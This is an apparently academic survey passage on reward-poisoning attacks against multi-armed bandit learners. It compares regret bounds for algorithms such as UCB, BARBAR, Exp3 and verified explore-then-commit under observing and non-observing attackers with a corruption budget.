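Every defence suffers some loss proportional to the attacker's budget C, because the attacker can make two arms look identical until the budget runs out. In Lykouris and colleagues' example, the attacker doesn't need to see the pulls, and knowing C doesn't help the learner.

An attacker who sees the pulls needs a much smaller budget to defeat a learner with low regret. If the learner guarantees regret of at most R on clean data, a budget of order R is enough, as noted earlier. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that a budget of 2R suffices to make the learner's regret linear on some problem. The following argument shows why (own derivation).

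If one of two arms, arm 1, is better by Δ, a learner with regret of at most R on clean data pulls arm 2 at most R/Δ times. Now suppose arm 2 is better by Δ, but an attacker lowers its reward by 2Δ whenever the learner pulls it. The recorded rewards look exactly like those of the first problem, so the learner again pulls arm 2 at most R/Δ times and loses Δ in nearly every round. The attacker has changed the rewards by 2Δ on at most R/Δ pulls, a total of at most 2R.

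A non-observing attacker would have to lower arm 2's reward in all T rounds for the same effect, a total corruption of 2Δ·T. BARBAR can therefore have low regret on clean data and still meet Gupta and colleagues' guarantee against this attacker.

Against an observing attacker, a learner therefore cannot have both low regret on clean data and high resistance. A learner that withstands a budget C must be prepared to incur regret of at least C/2 even when nobody attacks. The widened bonus meets this condition, since it adds about C to the regret for each inferior arm, and the theorem implies that no design could avoid the extra regret entirely.

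A learner that doesn't know the attack budget C cannot set the right allowance for it. Bogunovic and colleagues use an elimination algorithm that works in epochs and estimates rewards from the current epoch alone. It allows for a large attack budget in the early epochs, which are short, and for smaller budgets later. This adds a term of order C² to the regret, on top of the order-C term it would have if C were known. Any learner whose regret without attacks stays near √T must fail at some budget of order √T, where C² is of order T, so the squared term is unavoidable for such learners.

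Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) establish the same separation for ordinary arms. Against an observing attacker, they obtain regret of order (K/Δ)·log T + K·C when the budget C is known, and √(KT) + K·C², up to logarithmic factors, when it is unknown. In a run of a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so an observing attacker with a budget of a few thousand, leaving out constants and logarithms, can defeat a learner that doesn't know C and has near-optimal worst-case regret. For a fixed number of arms, BARBAR can keep its regret sublinear against a non-observing attacker whenever the budget is a vanishing share of T.

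Contextual bandits can avoid this limit. Bogunovic and colleagues show that if the contexts vary enough, a greedy learner that always picks the option with the highest estimate has near-optimal regret on clean data, and corruption adds only regret roughly linear in C. The learner doesn't explore deliberately or need to know C. The lower bound relied on the learner hardly ever sampling the option that looked worse. When contexts vary, each reward carries information about the shared weights, so the learner keeps collecting useful data even while it follows its current estimates (own observation).

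### Paying with exploration or verification

Epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate gains resistance by giving up reward. Suppose it explores in 5% of 50,000 rounds, again with means of 0.9 and 0.8, so that each arm gets 1,250 exploratory pulls. On clean data, the worse arm's exploratory pulls lose 125 in reward. To keep the worse arm in the lead, an observing attacker must cancel a difference of 0.1 on each of the better arm's exploratory pulls, which also takes a total change of about 125 (own calculation). The learner gives up about one unit of reward for each unit that the attacker must add to the budget, which is consistent with the lower bound of 2R.

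Zuo says UCB is perhaps the easiest of these algorithms to exploit, in contrast to randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* proposes two defence algorithms that make the learner's choices less sensitive to small differences in recorded reward. Both achieve a competitive ratio (the learner's total reward relative to the best arm's) arbitrarily close to 1.

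A learner with a ratio close to 1 can still have linear regret. If the best arm gives a reward of 0.9 in each of 50,000 rounds, a learner with a ratio of 0.99 can lose 450, and the permitted loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T (own calculation). Some sites might accept a permanent 1% loss in exchange for protection against attacks, but a researcher comparing algorithms by their regret would count the defence as a failure.

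Verification gives the learner rewards that the attacker cannot alter. For example, a shop might check a review against its payment records or telephone the customer. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* shows that a learner can restore regret of order log T, however much the attacker changes, by verifying an expected number of rewards that is also of order log T. It also proves that no learner can do this if the expected number of verifications is of lower order.

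Explore-then-commit is the simplest case. In the earlier example with T = 100,000, a designer who knows the gap would test each arm 154 times. If the site verifies those 308 rewards, which come from 0.3% of its rounds (own calculation), it chooses an arm using verified data. It then ignores all later rewards, so poisoning them cannot change its choice.

If the site can verify only B rewards, a variant of BARBAR limits the regret over T rounds to the order of the smaller of the attacker's budget C and T/√B, for a fixed number of arms and up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee covers only non-observing attackers. Halving T/√B takes four times as many verifications. With a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, T/√B is 10,000 (own calculation), so the verifications help only against budgets larger than 10,000.

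### Algorithms and attackers side by side

C is the total change to the rewards. For a non-observing attacker it is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm, and for an observing attacker it is the sum of the changes to the rewards received. The entries leave out logarithmic factors in the terms that contain C.

| Algorithm | Against a non-observing attacker | Against an observing attacker | Price without an attack |
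| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCB with a median or trimmed mean | Resists only while false rewards are a small share of every arm's record | The same | Less efficient use of the data; poorly suited to raw clicks |
| UCB or arm elimination with C/n in the bonus | Adds about C per inferior arm | The same | About C per inferior arm; the designer must know C |
| Multi-layer elimination | Multiplies the regret by about K·C | Fails at budgets near its clean regret | An extra factor of log T |
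| BARBAR | Adds order K·C | Fails at budgets near its clean regret | Very long epochs of nearly uniform exploration |
| Exp3 | Adds order C | Fails at budgets of order √T if the target's loss stays below the maximum | Regret of order √T |
| Tsallis-INF | Adds order C | Fails at budgets near its clean regret | More regret than UCB in short simulations |
| Robust elimination, C unknown | Adds at most order C² | Adds order C² | Regret of order √T |
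| Constant exploration | Resists budgets up to about its clean regret | The same | Linear regret at a low rate |
| Explore-then-commit with a verified test phase | Resists any budget | Resists any budget | Order log T verified rewards |
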